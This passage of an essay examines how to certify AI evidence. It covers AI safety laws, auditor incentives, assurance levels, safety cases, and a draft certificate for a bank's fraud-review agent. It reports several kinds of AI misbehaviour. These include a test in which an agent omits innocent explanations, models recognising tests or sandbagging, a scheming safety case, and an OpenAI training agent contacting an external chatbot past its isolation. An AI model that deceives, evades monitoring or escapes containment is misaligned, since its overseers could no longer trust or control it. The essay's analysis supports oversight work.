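| Law or agreement | False statements covered | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
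|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their own safety frameworks | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements by large developers under the act's reporting rules | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
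| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the European Commission by developers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has had the power to impose these fines since 2 August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Knowingly inaccurate statements, or false impressions, in reports on new models | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | A bill, not yet law |
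| White House accord | None specifically | None | Voluntary; outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The American laws treat honest mistakes differently. A developer might, for example, understate how often its graders saw a model's reasoning, as Anthropic's first disclosure about Claude Opus 4.6 did.

If the developer believed the figure it reported, it would not have violated the FRONTIER Act, which covers only knowing falsehoods. The bill also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but this adds little, because someone who knowingly makes a false statement is rarely acting in good faith.

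SB 53 does not contain the word "knowingly", so its good-faith exception matters more, and to qualify, the developer's statement would have to be honest and reasonable under the circumstances. The state's attorney general could argue that it was unreasonable not to read 100 random examples, which would almost certainly have exposed the error. The developer could reply that the figure was not material to catastrophic risk, or that nobody in the industry made such checks at the time. The EU can also fine developers for negligence, so a sincere belief may not be enough there either.

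SB 53's test seems better for a certificate. A signatory who can escape liability just by believing a statement has little reason to look for evidence against it. A reasonableness test gives the company an incentive to check, without punishing it for an error that a careful check would have missed.

These laws also have a weakness that no definition of falsehood can fix, because a developer that promises little can truthfully report that it kept every promise. SB 53, for example, lets developers write their own safety frameworks and forbids them to lie about whether they follow those frameworks.

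Removing the oath may matter less for statements to the US government, because federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency about a material matter, with or without an oath.

The American laws would also do little for the bank's customer. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. If someone lied in court about the review agent's error rate, prosecutors would have to rely on ordinary perjury law.

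### Verifiers who could lose their licence

The FRONTIER Act would also require outsiders to check developers' work. A large developer (at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years) would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework. A very large one ($10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue) would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would assess whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, including those for models the developer used only internally.

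The verifier would have to report at least every six months. It would send each report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to delay or soften bad news. The verifier's lead partner would certify that the report was accurate and omitted nothing material. The bill does not add "to the best of my knowledge and belief", so this is a much stronger statement than the one on the Michigan police form.

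The Department of Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified fell short of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

This gives verifiers a strong reason to be careful, but "acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can measure either precisely. A verifier could do excellent work and still lose its licence over a failure that nobody had foreseen. To protect itself, it might list every conceivable weakness, which could make the few important ones hard to find.

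The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three firms had one, because revoking it would leave very large developers with almost nobody to hire. The bill contains more practical grounds for revocation, such as failing to follow an approved plan or losing independence from the AI industry. A regulator could establish these from records before anything went wrong.

Even if Congress passed the bill soon, the checks would take time to start. The Department of Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier.

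The White House accord has a shorter timetable. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, they may at first have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate.

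### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report that they found no problems when one spent a week sending prompts to a model and the other spent months inside the company. To make the difference visible, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
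- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor can draw conclusions about risks across the company as well as in one product.
- **AAL-3** would leave still fewer of the company's claims unchecked, across its systems, its internal processes and the risks they create.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company that was large enough to matter.

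Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Depending on the level, an auditor might need to interview staff and see a model's internals, its training processes, records of the company's computing use, and minutes of safety decisions. Companies could limit the risk of leaks by showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on site.

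An audit of the breath-test machines at the lowest level might have compared Dennis's certificates with the official procedure and tested a few machines. At the next level, auditors could have interviewed the troopers he worked with, one of whom knew about the dead battery. To rule out deception altogether, they would have needed proof that he used a working thermometer at every calibration in seven years.

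Getting that kind of proof is also the main obstacle for AI. Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want developers to run pilots. An auditor at the highest level would have to establish that the company had no undisclosed training run and no missing logs, and that the tested model was the one its customers use. Hardware attestation and replayed training could eventually help, but existing prototypes are slow or work only on small models. Even an honest company may not know what is missing from its records, as Anthropic found after its first review of its cybersecurity tests.

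The levels would be useful in a certificate because they show how much the auditor took on trust. The statement "an outside firm audited the model" could describe an audit at any level. The signatory should name the level and list what the auditor asked for but did not receive. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require verifiers to report any material limits on their access.

Brundage and colleagues also want an auditor's conclusions to lapse, as a certificate should, when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

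### Who pays the auditor

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to keep the client happy. The FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits forbid the developer or the auditor from having a financial interest in the other, and forbid developers from making payment depend on the result. But the developer would still choose the auditor and could choose a different one the next year, so the auditor would have this incentive even if the contract didn't mention it.

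Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also suggest standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

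Some of its co-authors work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from such a system, so it is worth looking for evidence from elsewhere. A good experiment on industrial pollution comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements.

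Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Under the new one, they reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid. A pollution measurement is also easier to repeat than an assessment of a model's alignment. Still, the experiment suggests that the FRONTIER Act's ban on payment by result would leave much of the problem in place.

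A central fund would require someone to decide how much each developer paid in, and random assignment could send a cybersecurity firm to judge an alignment evaluation. Regulators could reduce the risk of such a mismatch by choosing at random among firms qualified for the job. For the bank's agent, it might be enough for a court to choose the testing firm from a list of qualified ones and order the bank to pay its fee.

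### Whether heavier penalties would make certificates truer

The effect of a penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false safety statement would earn a developer $50 million by letting it release a model a month early. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if discovery were certain. If each day counted as a separate violation, as in the FRONTIER Act, the fine for 100 days could reach $100 million. But if the chance of discovery were only 10%, the expected fine would be at most $10 million, still well below the $50 million gain.

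A government could respond by raising the maximum fine to more than $500 million, or by improving its checks until the chance of discovery exceeded 50%. Either would make the lie unprofitable on average. The larger fine would also make honest statements riskier. If there were a 1% chance that a regulator would mistake an honest error for a lie, the expected fine for a statement made in good faith would rise from $1 million to $5 million. Better checks would not add this risk if the auditors were careful about whom they accused.

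Honest companies would probably respond to heavy penalties by having lawyers rewrite their certificates, which could make them narrower or vaguer. "The agent left out an innocent explanation in 3 of 600 test histories" is narrower than "the agent is honest", and much more useful. "We take extensive measures to promote honest reporting" is so vague that it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove it false. Heavy penalties encourage both kinds of rewrite, but the vague one takes less work because nobody has to run a test.

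Lawmakers could make certificates less vague by specifying what they must contain, such as the version tested, the number of cases, the failures, and any contrary results the signatory knows about. A signatory who left out a required figure would have to explain why. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by listing topics for its reports on new models and by covering statements that convey a false impression. But a developer could still describe the results of its risk assessments in very general terms.

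Penalties can also discourage corrections. A signatory who discovers an error in an old certificate may keep quiet, because reporting it would give a prosecutor evidence against them. The law could protect people who promptly report their own honest errors and punish those who conceal them. If the bank found a fault in its test of the agent, it would then have a reason to tell the prosecutor within days, before another customer pleaded guilty because of a report the bank already doubted.

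## From evidence to signature, with a draft certificate

The bank's officer might now have a folder of findings: matching hashes for the model files, a test on 3,000 transactions, a testing firm's results on omissions, and a statement from the developer about training. None of these alone shows that it was reasonable to let the agent write a report that could help put someone on trial, so someone has to explain how they support that conclusion together.

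Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal version to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the armed forces have since adopted it.

### A small safety case for the bank's agent

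*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three basic parts of a safety case. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is data, such as logs and test results. Arguments explain why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims establish a larger one.

Critics then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself. An undermining defeater is a weakness in the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

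The bank's main claim could read, "On 3 March it was reasonable to let the agent write reports on personal accounts, because an investigator would check each one before the bank acted on it." This claim depends on five smaller ones, with evidence invented for this example.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent in use was the one the bank had tested | Matching hashes and a complete change log | None found |
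| 2. This customer's account was like those in the tests | It was within the tested limit of 200 transactions a month | Undercutting: the customer runs a market stall, and the limit concerns only the number of transactions |
| 3. The agent rarely reports innocent transactions | It reported 3 of 3,000 | Undermining: the bank left out transactions on which its two investigators disagreed, and the agent may do worse on those |
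| 4. The agent rarely leaves out an innocent explanation | It did so in 3 of 600 histories that tempted it to | Undercutting: it may have recognised the test |
| 5. An investigator checks every report | The bank's written procedure | Rebutting: logs show that investigators opened the account history for only 120 of 200 reports |

Even if all five claims were true, the main claim would also need the assumption that an investigator who opened the history would notice a missing explanation. Barrett and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into the case as "side-claims", so that someone can challenge them. This assumption is doubtful because an investigator who has just read a confident accusation may see what it describes, as the FBI's examiners did with Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint.

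The bank can respond to a defeater by finding more evidence, changing the system, narrowing the claim, or accepting the doubt and recording it. For claim 5, it could make the software refuse approval until an investigator had opened the history, though this would come too late for the report of 3 March. For claim 2, it could count the market traders in its earlier test of 2,000 innocent customers. If there were 40 and the agent had wrongly flagged 20, the bank would have to exclude market traders from the main claim. The evidence would then support the claim better, but the claim would no longer cover the customer on trial.

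### How confident the whole case can be

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in part of a case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, and its conclusion depended on all of them. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they had to be about 99.3% confident in each component.

They calculated this in two ways. The first multiplies the components' probabilities, which assumes the components are independent, and 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. The second adds the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% make about 5%. Adding is more cautious, because the total doubt can't exceed that sum even if the components are related. A full safety case has many more components, so each would need to be even closer to certainty. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim could make the target easier to reach.

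Suppose that, before anyone counted the market traders, the bank's officer had been 99%, 90%, 95%, 80% and 60% confident in the five claims. The product of these is 41%. If the bank fixed its checking procedure and confidence in claim 5 rose to 95%, the product would rise to 64%. Perfect evidence about the version would add less than half a percentage point to the original 41%, so the bank has good reason to work on the procedure first.

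The 41% itself means very little. The officer's 90% for claim 2 was a guess, and one count of market traders would have overturned it. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0, a method whose designers recommend its totals only for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively.

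To make the guesses more consistent, Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models act as a panel of experts. Other people could then repeat the exercise and read the reasoning. But several copies of a model may share a mistaken assumption, and repeating the exercise would reproduce it.

Probabilities are more useful for choosing what evidence to collect next. If the officer is 80% confident in claim 4, running the same 600 histories again will not help much. A good result might have a 99% chance if the claim is true and a 90% chance if it is false, because an agent that recognised the test once would probably do so again. Confidence would rise only to 81%. Suppose instead that investigators checked real reports for omissions, and that a good result had a 90% chance if the claim was true and a 30% chance if it was false. A good result would then raise confidence to 92%:

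(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92.

The 95% interval around an error rate is different from all of these figures. It accounts for chance in which cases the bank drew, but not for a biased sample, a model that recognises tests, or an investigator who never opens the file. A certificate should give the interval and list those other doubts in words.

### Google DeepMind's case and its reviewers

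In a published safety case, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

Barrett then led an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026). Six people spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with DeepMind.

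Many of their objections concern what the main claim covers. The case does not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" includes its tools and long-term memory. It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also doesn't specify how long it remains valid, although the company is working to improve some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it, much as a certificate should list the events that end its validity.

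They also disputed a central premise, that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. Two software failures caused severe harm without anyone needing stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

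CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but a saboteur with the same access could make a similar change and call it a mistake. The premise therefore looks wrong, and better test results for Gemini could not correct it.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked those abilities in real use, partly because nobody had ruled out sandbagging. The reviewers did not publish numerical scores for the evidence because the probabilities would have been too subjective.

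It is unclear whether Google DeepMind used this case to decide anything or meant it only as research, so the reviewers may have held it to a standard it was not meant to meet. They praised the company for publishing the case, and outsiders could find the weak premise only because the company had written it down.

### Evidence from before the final test

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that most safety cases for AI concern a finished model on the eve of release. In older industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

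They recommend a hazard log, a running list of possible dangers and what the organisation has done about each. Some risk will always remain, so a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. British safety law generally requires the owner to keep reducing a risk until further effort would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If the bank's instructions told the agent to prefer one clear story, deleting that line would take so little effort that the bank would struggle to justify leaving it in.

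The comparison with aircraft is weaker for training. Engineers can calculate how a change in a wing will affect its strength, but AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. Records of careful training are therefore weaker evidence than records of careful wing design. Training records can still reveal faults that tests of the finished model would miss, such as graders that could see the model's reasoning.

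OpenAI now accepts that the argument should begin during training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards during research, use by staff and public release.

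At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

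A safety case that cited those 35 seconds as the time needed to contain an escape would have an undercutting defeater. On 20 September, an agent in training sent a question to an external chatbot through a misconfigured network service. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the work. The 35 seconds measure how fast the machinery responds to a command, so the claim would also need evidence about how fast people decide.

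Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders search for such defeaters. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. They should be able to check much more than the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could.

### Whether a strong case is possible for the most capable models

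Sceptics doubt that anyone will soon make a high-confidence case for a model capable of catastrophic harm. In the earlier audit example, a clean result reduced the chance of a serious hidden flaw from 10% to 2.3%. If the acceptable limit were 0.1%, the developer would need further evidence about 23 times as likely to come from a sound model as from a flawed one, whereas a clean audit of that quality is only 4.75 times as likely (95% against 20%).

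Two more clean audits would bring the chance down to about 0.1%, but only if their mistakes were independent. A model that detected the first audit might well detect the others. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can ever provide the confidence that catastrophic risks require. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case said that tests of a model's behaviour alone cannot provide it.

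Another worry is that someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases are bad for researchers' thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Good cases do work this way, but a company racing to release its model has a strong incentive to write a case that doesn't.

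A partial case can still be worth making because it exposes assumptions. The bank's case did not justify the report on this customer, but making it led the bank to count the market traders. Others can benefit from this only if the bank publishes the defeaters it could not answer, and the certificate is the natural place for them.

### The draft

The certificate below is an illustration with invented facts, not a tested legal form. In it, a bank runs the model on its own servers. The bank's head of compliance signs the certificate at the prosecutor's request, fourteen months after the report, and the people who did the work sign the annexes.

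> **Clause 1 (identity and date)** The attached report is the agent's original output from the night of 3 March. The bank's logs show that the agent was running the model files, instructions, tools and settings in Annex A. Their hashes match those the bank recorded in its tests that February.

A reader could demand the stored output, the log for that night and both sets of hashes.

> Clause 2, conditions of use. On 3 March, as in the February tests, the agent could read accounts and write reports but had no access to the web. The bank tested personal accounts with up to 200 transactions a month, and this customer's account had 64. The customer trades at a weekly market, but only 2% of customers in one test did so.

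The evidence here would be the permission settings and network logs from both dates, the account history exactly as the agent read it, and a breakdown of the test accounts by customer type.

> Clause 3, training. An outside developer trained the model. In Annex B, the developer states that it searched the listed training files for this customer's name, address and account number, and for the accounts used in our tests, and found no match. I have not checked this claim.

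The defence could ask for the developer's data manifest, run log and search terms, and for a witness who can explain them.

> **Clause 4, error rates.** The bank tested the agent on 3,000 transactions that two investigators had judged innocent, leaving out any on which they disagreed. The agent reported three of them (0.1%; 95% interval 0.02% to 0.29%). In a second test, it flagged 60 of 2,000 innocent customers (3%; 2.3% to 3.8%). Investigators also followed up 200 of its real reports, chosen at random, and confirmed the suspicion in 18 (9%; 5% to 14%).

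Raw results, a written sampling method and a count of the transactions the bank left out should support this clause. The defence could also ask to run its own tests.

> **Clause 5, alignment tests.** A testing firm gave the agent 600 account histories that rewarded it for leaving out an innocent explanation. The agent left one out in 3 of them (0.5%; 95% confidence interval 0.1% to 1.5%). The firm used the same procedure on 30 other agents. It identified 8 of the 10 that a separate team had trained to leave out innocent explanations, and wrongly flagged 1 of the other 20. Nobody tested for other kinds of distortion or measured how often the agent recognised a test.

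A sceptical reader would want the 600 histories, the agent's reports on them, and the names of the people who judged those reports.

> **Clause 6, known faults.** In the second test in clause 4, the agent wrongly flagged 20 of the 40 market traders (50%; 34% to 66%). The log has no record of anyone opening this customer's account history before approving the attached report. Annex C lists every other fault that staff, customers or the developer have reported to the bank.

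The bank's hazard log and customer complaints would show whether the list is complete. The hazard log should also record who accepted each remaining risk.

> **Clause 7. Sources of my knowledge.** I compared the hashes in clause 1 myself. For clauses 2, 4, 5 and 6, I rely on signed statements from the people named in Annex D. Internal auditors compared clause 4 with the raw results and found no differences. For clause 3, I rely on the developer's word.

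The court could read those statements and the auditors' report. In a criminal trial, the people in Annex D might also have to testify.

> Clause 8, end of validity. Between the February tests and 3 March, nobody changed the agent's files, instructions, tools, permissions or safeguards, and it received no new kind of account. This certificate does not cover any report the agent wrote after such a change, or after 2 August that year. If a later test or incident contradicts anything here, I will tell the court and both parties within two working days.

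The change log would support the first sentence. The results of every test since February would show whether the bank already had something to report.

> **Clause 9 (Oath).** I declare under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct. I have not left out any result I know of that contradicts these statements. [Signature, name, position, date]

The oath doesn't include "to the best of my knowledge and belief", because clause 7 states what the officer knows and how they know it. A lawyer could ask what the officer read before signing, and whether anyone had removed a fault from an earlier draft.

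### Fact, estimate, and what nobody can sign

Some sentences in the draft contain both a fact and an estimate. For example, it is a fact that the agent reported 3 of 3,000 transactions on one day in February, while the interval of 0.02% to 0.29% is an estimate of the share it would report over many more transactions of the same kind.

| How someone could sign it | Statements about the bank's agent |
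|---|---|
| As fact | Which files and settings produced the report; what the agent could reach; the counts in each test; what the developer told the bank; which faults the bank knew about; what the officer checked |
| As an estimate with stated uncertainty | How often the agent reports innocent transactions like those tested; how often it flags innocent market traders; how often investigators would confirm its reports; how often it leaves out an explanation in situations like the testing firm's |
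| Nobody can sign it now | The agent is aligned; it never distorts evidence; it behaves the same when nobody is testing it; it has no undiscovered faults; its training data contained no trace of this customer |

Better tools could move some statements up the table. If developers could easily prove which files they had trained a model on, the list in Annex B would no longer depend on the developer's word. If researchers could reliably measure the effect of evaluation awareness, a signatory could estimate how differently the agent behaves outside tests. The statement "It has no undiscovered faults" will probably stay at the bottom, as it does for any large program.

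The table does not show whether this customer really split the deposits to avoid being reported. The court has to decide that from all the evidence.

### "Operating properly at all material times", rewritten

Under section 69, the bank could have certified that its computer was operating properly at all material times. For the agent, that sentence might become:

"On the night of 3 March, the agent ran without a recorded software fault, using the files and settings that the bank had tested in February. In those tests it reported 0.1% of innocent transactions and left out an innocent explanation in 0.5% of the histories that encouraged it to do so. It wrongly flagged half of the innocent market traders."

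The draft certificate replaces "operating" with a statement about logs, and "properly" with three measured rates, so the reader can judge whether they are good enough. It narrows "at all material times" to one night and explicitly links that night to the tests a few weeks earlier.

Section 69 also let a party show that a fault had not affected the document. Here the officer could write only, "I do not know whether the fault with market traders affected this report." That sentence would not satisfy section 69, though a manager who had never counted the traders could have signed the old formula honestly.

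### Whether so qualified a certificate is any use to a court

A judge might object that the old certificate at least gave an answer, while this one has nine clauses of figures and admissions that the court must interpret.

How serious this is depends on what the court has to decide. If the parties dispute only whether the report is genuine, clause 1 settles it in three sentences. If they dispute reliability, the judge needs to know whether anyone tested the agent on people like this customer and how it did, which clauses 2 and 6 cover. The judge could admit the eleven deposits as ordinary bank records and exclude the agent's conclusion about why the customer made them. If the certificate said only that the agent was working properly, the judge would have no basis for separating the deposits from the conclusion.

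The qualifications also differ from the mixture of knowledge and belief that the court rejected in *Emerson*, because each admission here has a definite subject that the other side can investigate.

Jurors may still mistake the 0.1% for the chance that the customer is innocent. The draft puts the 9% in the same clause to make that mistake harder, but a judge would be wise to keep both figures from the jury unless a witness explains them. A dishonest signatory could also use the format to hide faults, for instance by moving the market traders from clause 6 to page 40 of an annex. Requiring any fault relevant to the defendant to appear on the first page would help.

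Cost is a better objection, though a court could reserve such certificates for evidence that someone has reasonable grounds to challenge. Even for the bank's agent, a prosecutor who read clauses 4 and 6 might decide not to use the report. The prosecutor could instead ask a financial investigator to examine the account and testify about it, and the investigator might notice the market stall.
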